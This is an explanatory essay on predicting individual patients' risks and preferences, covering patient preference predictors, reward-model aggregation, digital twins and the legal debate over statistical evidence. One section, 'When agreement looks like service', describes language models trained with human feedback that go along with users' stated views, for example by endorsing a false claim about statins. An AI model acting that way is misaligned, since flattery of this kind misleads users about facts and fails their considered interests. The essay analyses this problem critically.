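The two sides can agree on this mathematics. Given the same information, the interventionist rule produces the most recoveries. Weighting harm more heavily can be consistent, but a doctor who does so when choosing between two options may need to know how many patients the treatment hurts, which trials seldom show. Nobody can prove mathematically how much worse it is to cause a stroke than to fail to prevent one. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki think statisticians should leave such judgments to the people making the decision, whereas Dawid and Senn say nobody should use the counterfactual approach in practice.

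Supporters of the counterfactual criterion often appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that doctors interpret it counterfactually. When trials show that two treatments have the same survival rate, doctors regard either as acceptable care, even though some patients might survive with only one of them. Medical ethics also forbids imposing undue risks, and we can state a risk without saying what would have happened to a particular patient.

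The law supports Sarvet and Stensrud's position less clearly. In American malpractice cases, courts ask whether the patient would have avoided the injury "but for" the doctor's action, which sounds like a counterfactual test. Sarvet and Stensrud read it as making a doctor liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to survive without it. A clinical trial could reveal both facts. But if a court asks only whether the treatment more likely than not caused the death, the answer can depend on how the patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

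Some evidence also suggests that people care about what might have been. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices, because the second pair has the same prizes with both probabilities divided by four. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki show that a utility that includes regret can. But economists have other explanations, and people who choose this way may not want a doctor to do the same for them.

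The statin lowers Ruth's risk of a heart attack or stroke by 2 percentage points, but a trial alone can't rule out that it causes one in 6 women in 100. If causing a heart attack or stroke is more than a third worse than failing to prevent one, the trial can't show that the pill is justified. If knowledge of how statins work showed that they cause one in at most 1 woman in 100, the pill would be justified as long as causing one was less than three times as bad as failing to prevent one.

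The extra weight may reflect the doctor's feelings about responsibility, which Ruth may not share. She might care only about her chance of staying well, and then a 6 per cent risk is better than 8. Or she might accept the higher risk to be sure that no pill she took had caused her stroke. That would be a reasonable choice, but a doctor who makes it for her without asking adds 2 percentage points to her risk for a preference she may not have.

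## Learning what a particular person values

Before a doctor or an AI system can act on Ruth's values, somebody has to decide whether to look for her preference, her considered preference or her welfare. Her preference is what she would choose now, with her current beliefs. Her considered preference is what she would choose after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and philosophers disagree about whether that involves more than getting what she wants.

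A system that serves one of these can fail another. Suppose Ruth refuses a statin because a friend had muscle pain on one. She might change her mind if she learned that dummy pills caused nearly as many symptoms as statins in a blinded trial. A system that only predicts her choices would predict the refusal but not correct her mistake. A system that explained the trial and then asked her would serve her considered preference. She might still refuse because she hates thinking of herself as a patient, and a system that aims to maximise her healthy years would then keep pressing her to take the pill.

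### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Some patients can't say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive (instructions for her future care), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

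*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while the best-interests standard means choosing what is best for the patient's overall well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question of fact, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. A statistical model can help only with the question of fact, and some families don't base their decisions on it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor, but the other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

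The people who decide for a patient, called surrogates, are usually relatives, and they often guess wrong about what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Surrogates were right in about 68 per cent of 19,526 pairs of answers. Those chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't seem to help either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies in which surrogates who had discussed or heard the patient's views did better.

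Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than most, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

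The rule and the surrogates can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In one national survey, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The table compares the rule with imaginary surrogates who are right about three-quarters of the patients who would want to be kept alive and three-quarters of those who would not.

| Of 100 patients in such a coma | Rule is right about | Surrogates are right about |
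|---|---|---|
| 75 who would refuse treatment | 75 | 56 |
| 25 who would want it | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 75 | 75 |

The rule is accurate about people in general, but it can't identify anyone who differs from the majority. If doctors followed it, all 25 patients who wanted treatment would die untreated.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want for various illnesses. A model fitted to the answers would estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose.

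*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used Swiss survey data on 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted better than the respondents' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. How impressive this is depends on how many respondents wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, answering "yes" for everybody would be right 65 per cent of the time.

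These respondents could speak for themselves. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate. Testing one on the patients who need it would be very hard because, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, nobody can ask them whether a prediction is right. Some die after doctors withhold treatment, and those who recover may want different things because of what they have been through. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are about to lose capacity, by comparing predictions from older data with what these people say shortly beforehand. Preferences can shift even without such an illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably.

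### Predicting from the patient's own words

A predictor based on surveys might find that most young women like S would not want tube feeding. Earp and colleagues (2024) propose a personalised predictor that could reach a different answer for S herself. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on texts such as her emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Developers could give the most relevant texts more influence by training the model on them more times. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, so that its predictions shift from the preferences of people like S towards her own as her data accumulate, much as the weighting formula does for repeated trials.

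A model personalised to one patient may have little relevant text to learn from. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient wrote in an email that he would never want to live if he couldn't communicate, his family can act on the email and doesn't need a prediction. If he wrote nothing relevant, it is unclear what a model could learn from his shopping history. The argument seems too strong, because a model could help by finding the email among thousands of others. There may also be useful evidence between these extremes, such as a series of earlier treatment decisions.

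Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested how well a language model can predict a patient's choices after seeing some of that patient's other choices. They built 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient repeatedly chose between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of the others correctly. In a separate experiment, it was right 53 per cent of the time after five choices, barely better than guessing, and 64 per cent after ten. Seeing more than ten choices improved its accuracy little.

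### Whether an accurate prediction is enough

Some philosophers object even to accurate preference predictors. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines a patient who has refused palliative care in a document written for exactly their current situation. The hospital provides it anyway, because 99.94 per cent of people with the same demographic characteristics prefer it. Nobody advocates using a predictor this way, but the case raises the question of what the patient could complain about. People can be wrong about their own preferences, so the statistic might be a better guide than the document to what the patient wants.

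Sharadin is inclined to reject the complaint that the hospital treats the preference as a product of the patient's age, sex and education, when the patient formed it for reasons. A dinner guest might bring wine because the host listens to public radio and such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The guest is using a correlation to please the host, but doesn't have to think that the host had no say in her own tastes. Courts are often unwilling to find someone liable on statistics alone, and Sharadin concludes that anyone who shares the courts' worry should have the same worry about predictors.

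The hospital may also have made a statistical mistake. Of 10,000 people like the patient, six don't want palliative care. Suppose all six refuse it in writing, and one in 10,000 of the others mistakenly does the same. Then six of the seven people with a written refusal mean it, and the hospital should follow the document. If instead one in 1,000 of the others makes this mistake, about ten of the 16 refusals are wrong, and the hospital has a statistical case for overriding them. We can't tell which situation we are in from the 99.94 per cent figure alone, because it doesn't take into account the written refusal, which is the most informative fact about the patient.

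The philosopher Stephen John objects to the evidence that predictors use. Earp and colleagues (2024) describe a strong form of this view, in which people who decide for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used. An observant Catholic might accept her religion as a reason for a treatment decision but not her age, and a predictor could use both. Defenders reply that the predictor uses her age only as evidence of what she wants. Earp and colleagues (2026) add that if a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma, it helps his family to know this even if they don't know why.

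That reply works for patients who care mainly about which treatment they get. Others may also care how people decide for them, and Earp and colleagues would respect a request not to use certain data, such as old social media posts. Sharadin (2019) raises another problem in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*. Even well-meaning, reasonable developers may include different facts or weigh them differently, so two good predictors could disagree about S, just as two good risk calculators can disagree about Ruth.

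### How one reward model merges many people's preferences

Language models also have to estimate what people want. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two responses to a request and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices how to score responses, and the chatbot is then trained to give responses that score highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a single reward model learns from people who want different things, as was usual at the time.

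The standard method assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores. If 80 per cent of people prefer a, the best fit makes its score higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank them by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. It amounts to the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others.

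This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals its actual average win rate. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores and the actual win rates rank the responses in the same order. The reward model is therefore calibrated for each response on average over everybody, but not for any particular kind of user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The version below uses invented utilities and assumes that 80 per cent of users have high incomes.

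| Response | Utility, high-income users | Utility, low-income users | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grant | 8 | 20 | 10.4 | 0.2 |

Information about the grant has the highest average utility but the lowest Borda count, because 80 per cent of users prefer both other responses to it. The chatbot therefore learns to give essay advice. Compared with hearing about the grant, this gives each high-income student 2 more units of utility and each low-income student 17 fewer.

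The comparisons record which response each person prefers but not by how much. If the grant information were worth 200 to low-income students instead of 20, the data would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

Merging preferences can also fail a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of users rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most users like A best, but the chatbot learns to give B because B has the highest Borda count, which is the average share of users who prefer a response to each alternative. A's count is 0.6, while B's is 0.7, the average of 0.4 against A and 1 against C. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and the chatbot would learn to give A. People who rate responses can therefore have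 a reason to misreport what they want.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a range of scores, which is wide when people disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging responses by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 per cent. But a wide range for the Pell Grant response would show only that students disagree about it, and the chatbot would still need to find out whether the student it is talking to has a low income.

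A developer can supply that information by giving the model the user's earlier conversations or choices, but the model may not make good use of them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing language models 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82 per cent of the time, so the choices contained enough information to predict the person's views, but the language models failed to extract it.

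### Models that imitate one person

Researchers have also built digital twins, which are language models given far more information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an encouraging experiment that built twins from interviews. Since people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. On a general survey of attitudes, the twins scored 0.83. But a model given only each person's demographics scored 0.74, so most of the twins' accuracy could have come from information about similar people.

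Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built a digital twin of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The topics included privacy, politics, hiring and shopping. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people.

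| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With the 500 answers, accuracy was 0.748, only 0.002 higher than with demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

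Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve when the accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. That helps a researcher compare people, but it helps less if a system offers support to anyone whose twin scores 5 or more, because the second person would be offered support despite having answered 4.

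The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers were closer to the ones the same language model gave without any personal information than to the answers of the people they imitated. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those people were, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They tended to be less accurate for people with less education or income. Peng and colleagues mention proposals for twins that negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. A twin with these errors might agree to online tracking that the person it represents would refuse.

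Most of these results come from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but no version had a correlation above 0.232. All these models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. A developer who wants to show that they do should report how much the personal data improve a prediction made from demographics alone, because total accuracy can be high without the personal data.

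### What asking can settle

If Ruth can answer, a prediction is a poor substitute for asking her. Even if a model gave a 90 per cent probability that she would refuse a statin, that would not entitle her doctor to decide for her. The decision is hers, so her own refusal would settle the matter.

Asking can also help people form new preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five rounds of scenarios. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the process. After a scenario about resuscitation, one of them sharply lowered the pain and cost they would accept. The scenarios may have revealed what these people cared about, or may have swayed them, and we can't tell which from such a small study. Some preferences depend on an experience that no questionnaire can provide. *Can Your AI Twin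 Meet People for You?* (2026) cites research on speed dating in which people's answers beforehand could not predict the part of their attraction that was specific to the person they met.

Good questions about what a person values make use of group data. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) proposes using a questionnaire to estimate how a patient weighs different outcomes, for example when deciding whether to take opioids for pain. Ruth's choice may need only one question. If data from other people indicate that a statin would lower her risk from 8 to 6 per cent, her doctor can ask whether a 2 in 100 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke is worth ten years of daily pills to her.

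Predictions can also help when asking people what they value. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. S could have fixed a wrong prediction with a few minutes of editing before her cardiac arrest, but nobody could have done so with confidence afterwards.

### When agreement looks like service

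A system that asks Ruth what she thinks can also go wrong by agreeing with her too readily. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with human feedback tend to adapt their answers to their users' stated views. Suppose Ruth says that statins don't prevent heart attacks, and an assistant agrees, advising her not to take one. She may rate the answer highly, and it would pass a test of whether the advice matches her stated choice. But if she would want a statin once she knew the facts, the assistant has failed to serve her considered preference.

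The same problem affects how developers measure success. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that participants and an early prototype agreed 86.7 per cent of the time. Because people may go along with a plausible suggestion, such a figure measures accuracy only if participants make their choices before they see the system's.

A better test would vary what the user says about facts and about values separately. If Ruth says she hates taking pills, the system should be able to change its advice, because she knows best how much they bother her. But the estimated fall from 8 to 6 per cent should not change if she says that statins don't work. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) examined how clinical language models respond when patients state their preferences. The models differed in the values they assumed by default and in how far they adjusted to the patient's,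 so two of them could give Ruth different advice even if she told both the same preferences.

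## Whether group evidence can treat someone as an individual

A model could estimate both Ruth's risk and her wishes accurately, and she might still object that it had judged women like her rather than her. Courts are familiar with this complaint. In a case decided in Massachusetts in 1945, a woman had sued a bus company after a carelessly driven bus harmed her on a street where only that company had a franchise to run a bus line. The court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her, but did not think that was enough to prove her case.

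*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a simpler version. A bus causes harm, and we know only that the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. A court will usually refuse to hold the company liable on that basis, but it will accept the word of an eyewitness who says the bus was the company's, even if she is right only 70 per cent of the time. Lawyers call the market share bare statistical evidence and the witness's report individualised evidence. Civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 70 per cent should be enough in both cases.

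To compare the two kinds of evidence, suppose there are 100 such accidents, each with a witness who identifies the company correctly 70 per cent of the time, whichever company it is.

| Accidents in 100 | Court relies on market share | Court relies on the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bus, Blue pays | 70 | 49 |
| Blue bus, Blue does not pay | 0 | 21 |
| Other bus, Blue pays | 30 | 9 |
| Other bus, Blue does not pay | 0 | 21 |
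| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

The court makes 30 mistakes either way. If it relies on market share, Blue pays for all of them and its competitors never pay for an accident. That seems unfair to Blue, but it doesn't explain why people also object when there is only one accident.

### A causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find group evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal link to the fact in dispute. In her example, Mrs Smith breaks both legs after swerving to avoid a taxi. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six in ten of the taxis in town that night. That proportion neither helped to cause the accident nor resulted from it. If a witness had seen a red taxi and reported it, the taxi's colour would explain the report. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party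 would help to explain the accident.

Statistics can also have such a link. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the employer's rejection of a particular applicant.

Thomson thinks causally linked evidence makes a correct verdict more than a matter of luck, though she doesn't claim that such evidence is more reliable. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts the first man of murder has good reason to believe him guilty, but a correct verdict would still be a matter of luck.

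By this standard, Ruth's risk estimate is better than a count of taxis. Smoking and high blood pressure help to cause heart attacks, so they are more like the drunken party. The deprivation index for her zip code is closer to the count of taxis, unless living in a poor area itself affects her heart. But her doctor can't have anything like an eyewitness report, because a heart attack that hasn't happened yet can't have caused any evidence. If doctors needed evidence of that kind to give advice about the future, they could hardly give any.

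### Sensitivity to the truth

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they see behind Thomson's account. They propose instead that market share fails a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would probably not have held it if it had been false.

They illustrate this with two lottery tickets. The first had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner has not seen the result. The second had a one-in-a-thousand chance, but its owner has checked a newspaper, which printed a different winning number. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the second ticket won is now also one in a million. Most people would say that only the second owner knows that the ticket lost. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, whereas the first owner would believe that the first ticket lost even if it had won.

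In the bus case, too, if another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still own 70 per cent of the buses. DNA evidence seems to pass the test even though it relies on statistics, because investigators would probably not have found the suspect's DNA at the scene if someone else had committed the crime.

Sensitivity explains the intuition well, but Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should value it for its own sake. They ask whether we would choose for our children courts that convict only on sensitive evidence or courts that convict fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they consider preferring knowledge to accuracy a kind of fetishism.

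Enoch and colleagues defend the law's suspicion of statistics on the practical ground that punishment should give people a reason to obey the law. At the rodeo, one more person buying a ticket would lower the share of gatecrashers only from 98 to 97.9 per cent, so convicting people based on that share would give nobody a reason to pay. They accept that courts may have no practical reason to treat statistics as inferior where such incentives are absent or outweighed.

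Ruth's 8 per cent fails the sensitivity test if she treats it as grounds for believing that she will stay well. The calculator would have given the same figure whether she was one of the 92 women in 100 who stay well or one of the eight who don't. But she can use the figure to decide about a pill without believing that she is in either group. Enoch and colleagues agree that statistics can make it rational, in a similar way, to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. Their argument about the courts also suggests that, if she had to choose, she should take an accurate group figure over a less accurate personal impression from her doctor.

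### Whether all evidence is about groups

Critics of the distinction reply that an eyewitness's report is statistical too. We trust the witness because she or people like her have usually been right in similar conditions. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, with or without a computer.

The numbers support this reply. When the witness says the bus was Blue, she is right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84 per cent. In a town where Blue ran only 10 per cent of the buses, a witness with the same eyesight would say "Blue" in 34 of 100 accidents and be right in only seven of them, or 21 per cent. So we can't tell how likely her report is to be right without knowing the market share, which is the evidence that courts distrust. We also have to decide which of her past identifications to count, perhaps only those at night or only those of buses,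 which is another reference class problem.

Thomson accepts that our confidence in any causal claim may ultimately depend on statistics, but she argues that a jury can still distinguish evidence probably caused by the bus's colour from evidence that would exist whatever its colour. That seems right, so the distinction holds. But it no longer supports the idea that individualised evidence lets us judge a person without comparing them with others.

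Courts don't apply the distinction consistently either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) notes that they accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over harmful substances. Suppose a disease affects 10 in 1,000 people who avoided a chemical and 21 in 1,000 otherwise similar people who were exposed to it. The chemical caused at least 11 of the 21 cases, or 52 per cent, but nobody can say which. If courts refused such evidence, these victims could rarely win. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for liability or even a criminal conviction.

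### Using everything one knows

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher who works on discrimination, proposed in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to us informs how we treat them (quoted in Beeghly 2018, *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*). His definition doesn't distinguish between kinds of evidence, so group statistics count as information, and ignoring them can be a failure to treat someone as an individual.

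Beeghly tests Lippert-Rasmussen's definition on a Philadelphia lunch counter that in 1965 refused to serve customers who looked gay, on the theory that they were troublemakers. An employee who could easily have watched how a customer behaved, but didn't, fails to meet the definition. But Beeghly then imagines a man who grew up in a closed sect and thinks of the protesters outside as degenerates. He meets the definition because he has no reasonable access to better information, yet he plainly wrongs them. This shows that the definition can't explain every wrongful stereotype. It could still be right about what treating someone as an individual involves, because the man's contempt could be wrong for a different reason.

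The definition is also hard to apply to statistical models. If we have no data on other Canadian scouts, it is unclear what it would mean for both facts about Alfred to inform our estimate. Adding features can also make a model's predictions worse, so a developer has to be able to satisfy the definition by considering a fact and then leaving it out.

### Respect for a person's own choices

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can shape their own lives. He says that respecting this ability requires giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of the choices through which they have done so. He compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. One of his examples is an employer who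 rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

Eidelson allows us to consider group membership. He argues that respect can even require us to consider a student's race, if racial bias has distorted the record of what that student achieved.

Most models treat a choice like any other feature and keep it only if it improves the predictions. This need not conflict with Eidelson's view, because it is reasonable to give weak evidence a small weight. The more serious problem is that developers may never record the choices. The Catalan prison data included progress in rehabilitation, so a scoring rule could use it. A prisoner who had changed could fairly complain about a model that used only age and past convictions, however accurate it was on average. He could make the same complaint about an official who considered only those two facts.

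Eidelson also thinks that predictions about a person's choices must leave room for the person to choose otherwise. Beeghly gives the example of a woman at a party. Someone who expects her to pick up a baby because most women would still allows that she might not, while someone who thinks biology compels women to do so treats her as if she had no choice.

### What a calibrated score means for one member

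Developers sometimes answer such complaints by showing that a score is calibrated within each racial group. People then often say the scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu tests this claim with Emily, an invented 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex.

| People with a score of 8 | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
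| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Emily belongs to all five groups, so calibration by race doesn't establish that her own score means an 80 per cent risk. If officials detain everyone whose risk is above 75 per cent, the choice of group determines whether they detain her. Calibrating for more groups helps, but no imperfect model can be calibrated within every group, because we can always define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong.

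Hu adds that the promise of a shared meaning is useful only in rather odd circumstances, where we know that the calibrated groups include the right one for Emily but have no general way of finding each person's right group. If we had one, we could look up the rate in that group and would not need the promise.

This is a good argument against telling Emily that calibration guarantees her fair treatment, but calibration is still worth checking. Developers can see from the 67.5 per cent figure that the score is too high for women, and an official who knows Emily's sex has a reason to use 70 per cent instead of 80.

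### Punishing, excluding and advising

How much these objections matter depends on what someone does with the prediction. Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who mistook a lawyer for the defendant. A likelihood alone might have justified politely asking him whether he was the defence attorney, but it could not justify treating him as the accused. Punishment also expresses blame, and blame may require knowledge, although Enoch and colleagues leave that question open.

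Even when it involves no blame, excluding someone can make them bear the consequences of a wrong prediction for somebody else's benefit. *You are not worth the risk* considers an employer who rejects every applicant who smokes, because studies suggest that smokers are less productive as a group. The employer gains from this policy on average, but a productive smoker misses out on the job. When Ruth's doctor asks whether she smokes, her answer helps the doctor estimate a risk to Ruth herself. She is the one harmed if the estimate is wrong, but she also benefits if it is right, and she can reject the advice.

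Advice has its own standard of honesty, which Thomson explains with another lottery. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and says he may as well throw the tickets away. Alfred is 95 per cent likely to be right, but he has invited Bert to rely on his word as if he had inside information. If Bert throws the tickets away and then wins, he will have to wait six months for the prize. Thomson thinks Bert can complain even if he loses. Alfred could properly have said that Bert would very probably lose.

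A doctor who told Ruth that she would not have a heart attack would make Alfred's mistake. If the doctor instead tells her that about 8 in 100 women with similar records have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, she knows where the figure comes from and can decide how much to rely on it.

### What consent changes

If Ruth asks for the estimate and decides for herself what to do with it, the demand for individualised evidence is much weaker. Nobody is blaming her, and she needs a good estimate more than she needs to know what will happen. She can reasonably agree to be compared with other women because the comparison helps her.

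Ruth's consent doesn't make the estimate accurate, so Hu's objection still applies. She has as much reason as Emily to ask whether the estimate holds for people who share other facts about her. Agreeing to one use of the estimate also doesn't mean agreeing to another. If the same hospital has too few places and uses the same estimate to turn her away, the estimate no longer serves her.

Consent can also limit what a doctor should know. Ruth's private messages might improve a prediction of what she wants, but she may not want anyone to read them. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition can allow for this if information she withholds counts as not reasonably available. A patient like S can't give or refuse this permission, which is one reason preference predictors raise harder questions for her than for Ruth.

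Eidelson's concern applies even when the doctor means well and the prediction is accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with Ruth's features stop taking statins within a year, so her doctor never mentions the drug, to spare her the trouble. The doctor is probably right that Ruth would have stopped, but Ruth never gets the chance to be among the 40 per cent who continue. The doctor could instead tell her the figure and ask what would make it easier to keep taking the pills.
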